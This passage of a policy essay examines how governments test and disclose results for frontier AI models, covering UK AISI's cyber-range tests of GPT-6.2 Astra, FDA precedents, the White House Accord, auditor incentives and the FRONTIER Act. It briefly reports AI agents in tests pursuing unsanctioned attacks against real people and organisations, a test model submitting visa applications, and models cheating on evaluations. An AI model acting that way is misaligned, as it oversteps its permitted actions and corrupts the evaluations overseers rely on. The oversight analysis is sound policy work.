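The instruction may also have changed less than it seems. The model assessments on NIST's list from CAISI's founding until June are also of Chinese models. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, so it was already keeping most of its results private.

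American customers can learn more from their government about some Chinese models than about the American ones they are more likely to use. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The strongest American models, which the assessment doesn't name, completed 28.5 steps on average, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. One likely reason for this difference in disclosure is that testers can examine a public Chinese model without its developer's cooperation, whereas American developers lend CAISI unreleased models under voluntary agreements.

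Members of both parties have objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe software. Khanna (2026), a House Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to justify the reported block by 1 September. He also cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Neither letter seems to have received a public reply.

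UK AISI has kept publishing even when the news was bad for the institute. It disclosed that AI agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations, then on 23 October published a further analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack. An institute that kept all its results private could have withheld news of the incident too.

But UK AISI doesn't publish a separate report on every model. In its first two years it studied more than 30 frontier systems, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* mostly describes how they have changed as a group. In July 2026 AISI compared new results with "internal evaluations" from 2025. If AISI hasn't published a report on a model, the public can't tell whether it never tested the model or tested it and found something worrying.

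### The test of GPT-6.2 Astra

UK AISI's report of 1 December 2026 is a good example of how much a government tester can disclose. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and a technical paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describe how three OpenAI models tried to break into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network so far.

The testers had planted a weak route in earlier networks. Zero Energy had none, so the models had to find their own way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

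| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11; an unrelated fault stopped a twelfth | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Because the institute gave the number of runs, readers can judge how reliable the result is. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were 78%, it would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so its true rate is probably higher.

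The medians are also useful, because many headlines used the fastest run. That run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but a typical run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also corrects the claim that the model did in five hours what took humans five months. Five months was how long the network took to build, and nobody had measured how long human attackers would need.

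The institute disclosed conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. It had also mistakenly given the models more access to internal systems than it intended. The models had no passwords, but they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold. Someone who saw only "12 out of 12" would probably think that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately next time.

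The models had no internet access, which made the test harder. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks, so the models had less to search but fewer ways in. The institute describes the results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

Readers still have to take a lot on trust. They can't repeat the test, because the public can't get GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off. The institute also wants to use Zero Energy on other companies' models, so it has good reason to keep the network private. Nobody can tell from the scores how much the set-up mistake helped, and the institute can't say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier networks.

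It is also unclear whether the findings affected the launch. The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ran from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, on 17 November. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards than the tested version had. The company may have planned those safeguards anyway.

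### When companies describe their own reviews

System cards and similar documents are often the only public source of information about outside testing. They can be detailed, but the developer decides what to include. For example, OpenAI writes in a safety overview that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and cites internal and external testing. A reader can't tell from this how long the external testers had or what they failed to break.

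The public also learns more when evaluators publish their own results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security company Irregular, gives the model's success rates on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels may not match what is difficult for a model, or there may have been too few challenges to compare the levels reliably. Readers couldn't have noticed this if they had only heard that Astra was "much better at hacking".

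Companies' summaries matter most when the government says nothing. The public knows what CAISI thought of Fable 5's safeguards mainly from Anthropic's account. That account may be fair, but drug companies have a poor record of summarising unfavourable reviews of their drugs.

### The FDA's refusal letters

When the FDA declines to approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the problems. For decades the agency kept most of these letters private unless it later approved the drug, so investors, doctors and patients had to rely on the company's press release, if there was one.

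Lurie, Chahal, Sigelman and colleagues worked at the FDA and could read the letters it sent to companies when it did not approve a new drug. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (BMJ, 2015), they compared 61 of these letters with what the companies had announced. The letters contained 687 statements about problems, and the press releases matched only 93 of them, or 14%. In 11 cases the company issued no press release. The FDA asked for new clinical trials on safety or effectiveness in 32 letters, and 13 companies didn't mention this. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one company disclosed this.

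In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters from 2020 to 2024. The letters concerned drugs the agency had since approved, and many were already in its public files, so the release disclosed less new information than its size suggests. In September the agency also released 89 letters about applications that were pending or that companies had withdrawn, and promised to publish new letters soon after sending them.

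The letters show that many refusals have little to do with whether a drug works. Some are for faults at a factory, which a company may be able to repair without another trial. In others, the FDA questions the main clinical trial. A press release that says only that the FDA "requested additional information" could describe either, but the difference matters a lot to a patient waiting for the drug.

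The FDA removes trade secrets and confidential business information from its letters before publishing them, which is strong evidence that a regulator can explain an unfavorable decision without revealing how a product is made. If officials held back Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, they could similarly describe the danger they found without revealing how its developer trained it.

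The precedent is weaker on two other points. A detailed account of how Heron broke into a network might help someone attack a hospital, while a letter about a drug's side effects wouldn't. And a drug company has to apply to the FDA to sell its product in the United States, even if it dislikes the publicity, whereas an American AI developer can decline a voluntary review.

### Would publication drive developers away?

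The worry that publishing results could discourage cooperation is reasonable, because both institutes depend on developers for early access to models. A company that expects an embarrassing report might send its model late or not at all.

A little evidence suggests that developers will still give a reviewer early access after it publishes unfavourable findings. Six weeks after UK AISI published its findings about GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks, the institute was testing a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released. Anthropic didn't give the institute early access to Mythos 5.1, but the reason may have been the US administration's request not to share new models with Britain, rather than the publicity.

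Developers may also object to publishing some results more than others. A high hacking score makes a model look powerful and may help to sell it to security firms, but a developer is unlikely to want customers to read that the model's safeguards are weak. If publication needs the developer's consent, the public may learn much more about what models can do than about how easily someone can misuse them. Officials could avoid this by agreeing before testing starts on what they will publish. The developer could then correct factual errors and ask them to remove secrets, but it couldn't veto a bad result.

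Publishing results also helps people who will never use the model. After the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. A hospital can't do that if only the government and the developer know how good the new models are at hacking.

### Publishing in stages

Officials have options between publishing a full report on a review and saying nothing. The table compares five grades of disclosure with what the public knows about two real cases.

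| What officials disclose | Example for Heron | US review of GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI test of GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A review took place | Officials reviewed Heron before launch | Known from OpenAI's president | Published |
| Its length | 26 days, including a 4-day pause | Not public | 10 to 13 November |
| Its outcome | Six weeks of limited access | Not public | None, because the institute doesn't decide on releases |
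| A summary of the reasons | Heron took over well-defended networks, and its safeguards had a gap | Not public | None needed |
| Technical findings | Scores, test conditions and known errors | Not public | Success rates, times, costs and limits |

Keeping the first three secret is hard to justify once a model is on sale. They contain nothing about how to attack anyone, and they would let outsiders distinguish a delay the government requested from one the company had planned. The case for waiting is stronger before launch, because competitors could infer from a review's existence alone that a new model is nearly ready. But if officials restrict a model that people already use, they should announce the restriction immediately, since customers will notice it anyway and need to know how long it may last.

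The summary of reasons could appear with the decision. It would leave out the exact weakness, but it should give enough detail, beyond just "national security", for another developer to see whether its own model might have the same problem.

Reviewers can wait to publish a technical finding until the developer has fixed the weakness it describes. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and AI reviewers could set a similar deadline. If a finding was still dangerous at the deadline, an official would have to decide in writing to keep it secret for longer. Without a deadline, officials could easily forget about a finding or keep it private because it was embarrassing. Some findings, such as those about biological weapons, might never be safe to publish.

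### Annual figures and reports to Congress

Some reviews will end without any public decision, for example because a developer abandons the model. Annual statistics can include these cases without naming anyone. CFIUS, the committee in the wind-farm case, must report to Congress every year and publishes a version of the report without the secrets. Its counts of withdrawn cases give outsiders some idea of how often companies give up before a formal decision.

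An annual report on AI reviews could give the number of models submitted, decisions of each kind and withdrawals, as well as how long reviews took. An average time alone wouldn't be enough. If 19 reviews took 15 days each and one took 115, the average would be 20 days, even though one developer waited almost four months. The report should therefore also include the length of the longest review and the number that ran past the limit.

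Because there are so few frontier developers, people will sometimes guess which company a figure refers to. This is a reason to publish some figures yearly instead of monthly, but not to withhold them, since most of these companies announce their launches anyway.

Congress could receive a classified version with the names, scores and thresholds. Members of the relevant committees could check whether two models with similar results received similar decisions, which the published figures can't show. They could also compare the classified findings with what companies told their customers, as Lurie and colleagues did with the FDA's letters.

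## Who should run the reviews, and under what law?

Public reports, deadlines and appeals last only if somebody has a duty to provide them. An executive order is a weak way to create that duty because the next president can cancel it. President Trump cancelled President Biden's AI order on the day he returned to office, as the Congressional Research Service notes. A law would last longer, but Congress would first have to decide who reviews the models. The main candidates are security agencies, a civilian testing body, a regulator that can refuse a release, and private auditors.

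### Security agencies or civilian testers?

The administration has put security agencies first, with the NSA in the lead. The best reason to give them the job is their expertise. The NSA studies foreign hackers, so it can test Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, on problems that a civilian tester may not know exist. It also has secure computers and staff with security clearances, and it could start without waiting for Congress.

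But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks. If Heron finds a flaw in software that a hostile government uses, the NSA staff who protect American systems will want it repaired, while those who spy may want it left alone. An official who hopes to use Heron for spying has a reason to delay its release that has little to do with public safety. Outsiders would struggle to notice this motive because the agency keeps so much of its work secret.

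A voluntary review doesn't have to be led by security agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026), published four weeks before the executive order, proposed that developers could choose to share with CAISI any models that have materially new capabilities. The director of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, could then fund work to help governments and private organisations prepare for any threat. The think tank found it unclear what authority would let the president force developers to take part, but existing law already allowed voluntary tests. It expected developers to benefit too, by avoiding a backlash for knowingly releasing a model that threatened critical systems and perhaps heading off stricter rules.

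This is a good case for starting with voluntary tests, since nobody had to wait for a new law, but a weaker one for relying on them permanently. Both incentives work best on a famous company that expects the public to blame it and Congress to act. A little-known developer that plans to publish its model's weights might not worry about either.

Civilian testers have the best record on openness, as UK AISI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra shows. Their weaknesses are money and access. CAISI is small, and even UK AISI doesn't always get early access to new models. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, which suspended Fable 5, so its staff may find it hard to publish results that embarrass their superiors. Congress could solve much of this by giving CAISI a budget, a right to see models and a duty to publish.

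### Does drug-style approval suit AI?

Neither kind of tester can stop a launch, but an approval agency could. *Certified Safe* argues for an approval system based on aircraft certification. The main attraction of such a system is that the company has to show that its product is safe. A developer can refuse to give voluntary testers access and still launch on schedule. Because it can't launch without approval, it has a strong reason to cooperate with an approval agency and to pay for better tests.

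Daniel Carpenter, who also studied the FDA's deadlines, and Carson Ezell examined the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They found four reasons why a simple copy of drug approval would fit frontier AI badly:

- **The product is hard to define.** A pill has a fixed formula, while Heron changes whenever somebody trains it further or gives it new tools.
- **The harms are deeply uncertain.** Regulators may not know what kinds of harm to look for, let alone how likely they are.
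- **The risks can spread.** A drug trial measures what happens to the people who take the drug. A trial of Heron with 1,000 volunteers could go perfectly and reveal nothing about the one user who attacks a hospital.
- **Many organisations are involved.** One company may train a model, another may adapt it and a third may sell it, so a licence for the first might miss what the others do.

Carpenter and Ezell left open the possibility that approval could work. They thought better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could help with some of these problems.

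Some tests have improved a lot since then. A regulator could reasonably base a decision on a hacking test that a model passes 12 times out of 12. But METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely depending on how METR counted cheating. If a licence had depended on those estimates, the method of counting cheating would have determined whether the model got one.

Approval is fairer than its reputation suggests. Unlike the informal request to limit GPT-5.6, a refusal is a formal decision, so a developer can ask for reasons and challenge it in court, unless Congress prevents this. The larger problem is delay, because a new agency would have to recruit people whom AI companies pay very well, and developers would have to wait while it did.

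### The White House Accord

The administration's latest measure relies mostly on companies to check themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Microsoft, which agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, isn't among them.

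Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
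3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees this work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Companies arrange these checks themselves, so Heron's developer could complete all four layers and launch the model without any official having tested it.

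The accord had no deadlines until the White House announced some on 3 December, after a meeting with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

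The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. An auditor who arrives early can point out gaps while the company is still writing its standards, but if it helps to write them, it will later be checking some of its own work. Each company also sets its own standards, so two companies could meet the January deadline with very different rules.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later.

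### The Super Intelligence Force

A task force of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, follows up on the accord. President Trump announced it on 4 October and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

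The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, this started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. The group also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. The report will cover cyber threats to critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The first official meeting didn't discuss new laws or rules.

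Clayton and the national cyber director will run a working group on the accord, while Michael builds a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The group's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders told companies they wouldn't tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs.

It is less clear what they could do about either. The accord is voluntary, so the task force would have to rely on powers that its members or other agencies already have. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can sue companies that deceive their customers, which could include a developer that advertised an audit it never had. But such a case would punish the false claim without stopping a dangerous release.

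### When developers pay their auditors

The strongest argument for private auditors is that they can hire specialists at market rates and work inside a company all year. A government tester with 30 days can measure what Heron does, but an auditor could also check who has access to its weights and whether staff follow the safety rules. The accord's signatories have accepted this approach, and some members of Congress want to require it.

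The obvious weakness is that developers pay their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. A favourable report can also mislead customers if the developer kept the largest risks out of the audit's scope. These gaps are real, although Desai's firm sells AI audits and could gain from stricter standards.

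There is good evidence that this kind of conflict affects results. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

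Judging an AI company's safety controls is harder than measuring pollution, so an AI audit would be harder to recheck. The same difficulty gives an AI auditor more room to be generous without writing anything clearly false.

An invented example shows why occasional rechecks may not be enough. Suppose an auditor earns $10 million a year from Heron's developer and finds a serious weakness. Reporting it cuts the auditor's chance of keeping the client next year from 90% to 50%, which costs it $4 million on average. If the auditor hides the weakness and is found out, it loses other work worth $40 million. It therefore does better financially, on average, by hiding the weakness whenever the chance of discovery is below 10%. If five years of fees are at stake, reporting the weakness costs $20 million on average and the cut-off rises to 50%.

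The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main pending bill on auditing, would remove some of these incentives. Neither a large developer nor its auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer couldn't make any payment depend on the result. But the developer would still choose the auditor and could choose a different one the following year, so the problem in the example would remain. The Gujarat method would solve more of the problem. Developers could pay into a common fund, and officials could assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from the fund.

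A common fund wouldn't solve the shortage of good methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a blueprint for federal AI rules because the blueprint's audits and other important requirements depend on methods that don't exist yet. Without an agreed method, even an honest auditor may miss a danger or disagree with another honest auditor about the same company.

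An industry body could develop those methods and apply them to all its members. American stockbrokers already belong to FINRA, a private organisation supervised by a federal agency, which writes rules and can fine or expel members. An AI equivalent could update its tests faster than Congress could change a law. But its largest members might write rules that suit themselves, for example by requiring audits that a start-up can't afford. The companies in the accord have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but that is far from creating a body that can punish them.

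### How the four arrangements compare

| | Openness | Fairness | Speed | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review by security agencies | Poor, because the tests and framework are secret | Developers can decline, but have little to appeal against | Can start quickly; the June order allows up to 30 days before release to partners | Very good on hacking |
| Civilian testing body | Good if officials let it publish | Can use the same methods for everyone, but only on models it receives | Days for basic tests, weeks for thorough ones | Good, but limited by money and access |
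| Regulator that can refuse release | Good if the law requires published rules and decisions | Strongest formal rights, but also the most power over developers | Probably slowest, because a model waits until the agency decides | The agency would have to build it |
| Private auditors or an industry body | Depends on the contract or law | Weak if each developer chooses its own auditor and standard | Can work all year without delaying launches | Can hire specialists, but lacks agreed methods |

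No arrangement does well on everything, but the work can be divided among several organisations. A civilian body could test models and publish the results, with the NSA contributing the classified tests. Auditors could check what companies do internally between releases. A separate official could have the power to stop a launch, so that the testers wouldn't have to rule on their own findings. This division would also make it easier to see whether a problem came from a bad test or a bad decision.

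### What Congress is considering

The Congressional Research Service says Congress could either keep relying on voluntary cooperation or require tests of some models before release. The clearest proposal for compulsory testing is a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a programme that offers standardised and classified tests. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* adds that developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models before release.

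The senators' bill, proposed in September 2025, hasn't passed Congress. It would treat developers above the threshold more equally than a voluntary scheme, because none could decline. The Energy Department also has supercomputers and scientists with security clearances at its nuclear weapons laboratories. However, classified tests could leave the public knowing as little as it does now.

The Congressional Research Service also mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. The bill mainly addresses discrimination, so it would not replace a test of whether Heron can break into a network.

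The broadest proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They released a 269-page draft for public comment on 4 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The first part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) covers CAISI, transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override state laws for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

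On 23 July the two representatives and four colleagues introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of the same project (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). It has three levels of duties, each adding to the one before.

| Developer | Who counts | Main duty | When |
|---|---|---|---|
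| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with the model's uses, limits and risk assessments | Before or at each release of a new or substantially changed model |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor to check that it follows it | Audit every year |
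| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a government-licensed organisation to assess whether its safety measures are adequate | Assessment report at least every six months |

The bill requires no government test before release and no waiting period. Heron's developer could meet the deadline by publishing its risk report on the morning of the launch. It could black out trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it would have to explain why and give the government a complete copy. If it first released Heron to partners in confidence for security reasons, it could delay the public report until the wider launch, as long as officials received their report on time.

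Under the bill, licensed organisations would send each report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems and 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If an organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. An organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act.

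These assessments would be too infrequent to cover every release. At Anthropic's recent pace, a company would release about six flagship models between two reports. Officials could order an extra assessment after a major change, but they wouldn't have to. The system would also start slowly, because officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and very large developers would have up to a year after the first licence to hire a licensed assessor. If the first licence came on the last of those 180 days, the requirement might not apply until about 18 months after the bill became law.

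The bill also has the usual problem with compute thresholds. Officials could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, so Wren, the smaller imaginary model, would stay outside the law even if it were better at hacking than Heron.

The FRONTIER Act hasn't become law. In September it was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's supporters, had pushed for the committee to consider it that month and to add rules on containing AI models after the Hugging Face break-in. Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress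 ends in early January 2027.

In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This would help because a review before release can easily miss such use. A developer could use Heron to build its successor months before either model reaches the public. The FRONTIER Act addresses part of the same problem by requiring large developers to send officials a summary of the risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. The October proposal isn't yet a bill.

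### An emergency power with limits

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack.

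According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a first order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Developers would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for ending it. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could then go to court.

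Anthropic would have had much clearer rights under these rules than it had in June. It would have known what worried the government and what it needed to fix. But it might not have got Fable 5 back any sooner, since the first order alone could last two and a half times as long as the 18-day suspension. Its argument that other AI models could find the same flaws might also have helped less than it hoped, because the bill's exclusion for easily available information doesn't apply if the only other source is another general-purpose AI model.

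The power would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still send surprise export-control letters if they gave a different reason, such as the "diversion risks" they cited over Fable 5. Congress could prevent this by applying the same requirements for reasons, time limits and hearings to any export-control order against an AI model.
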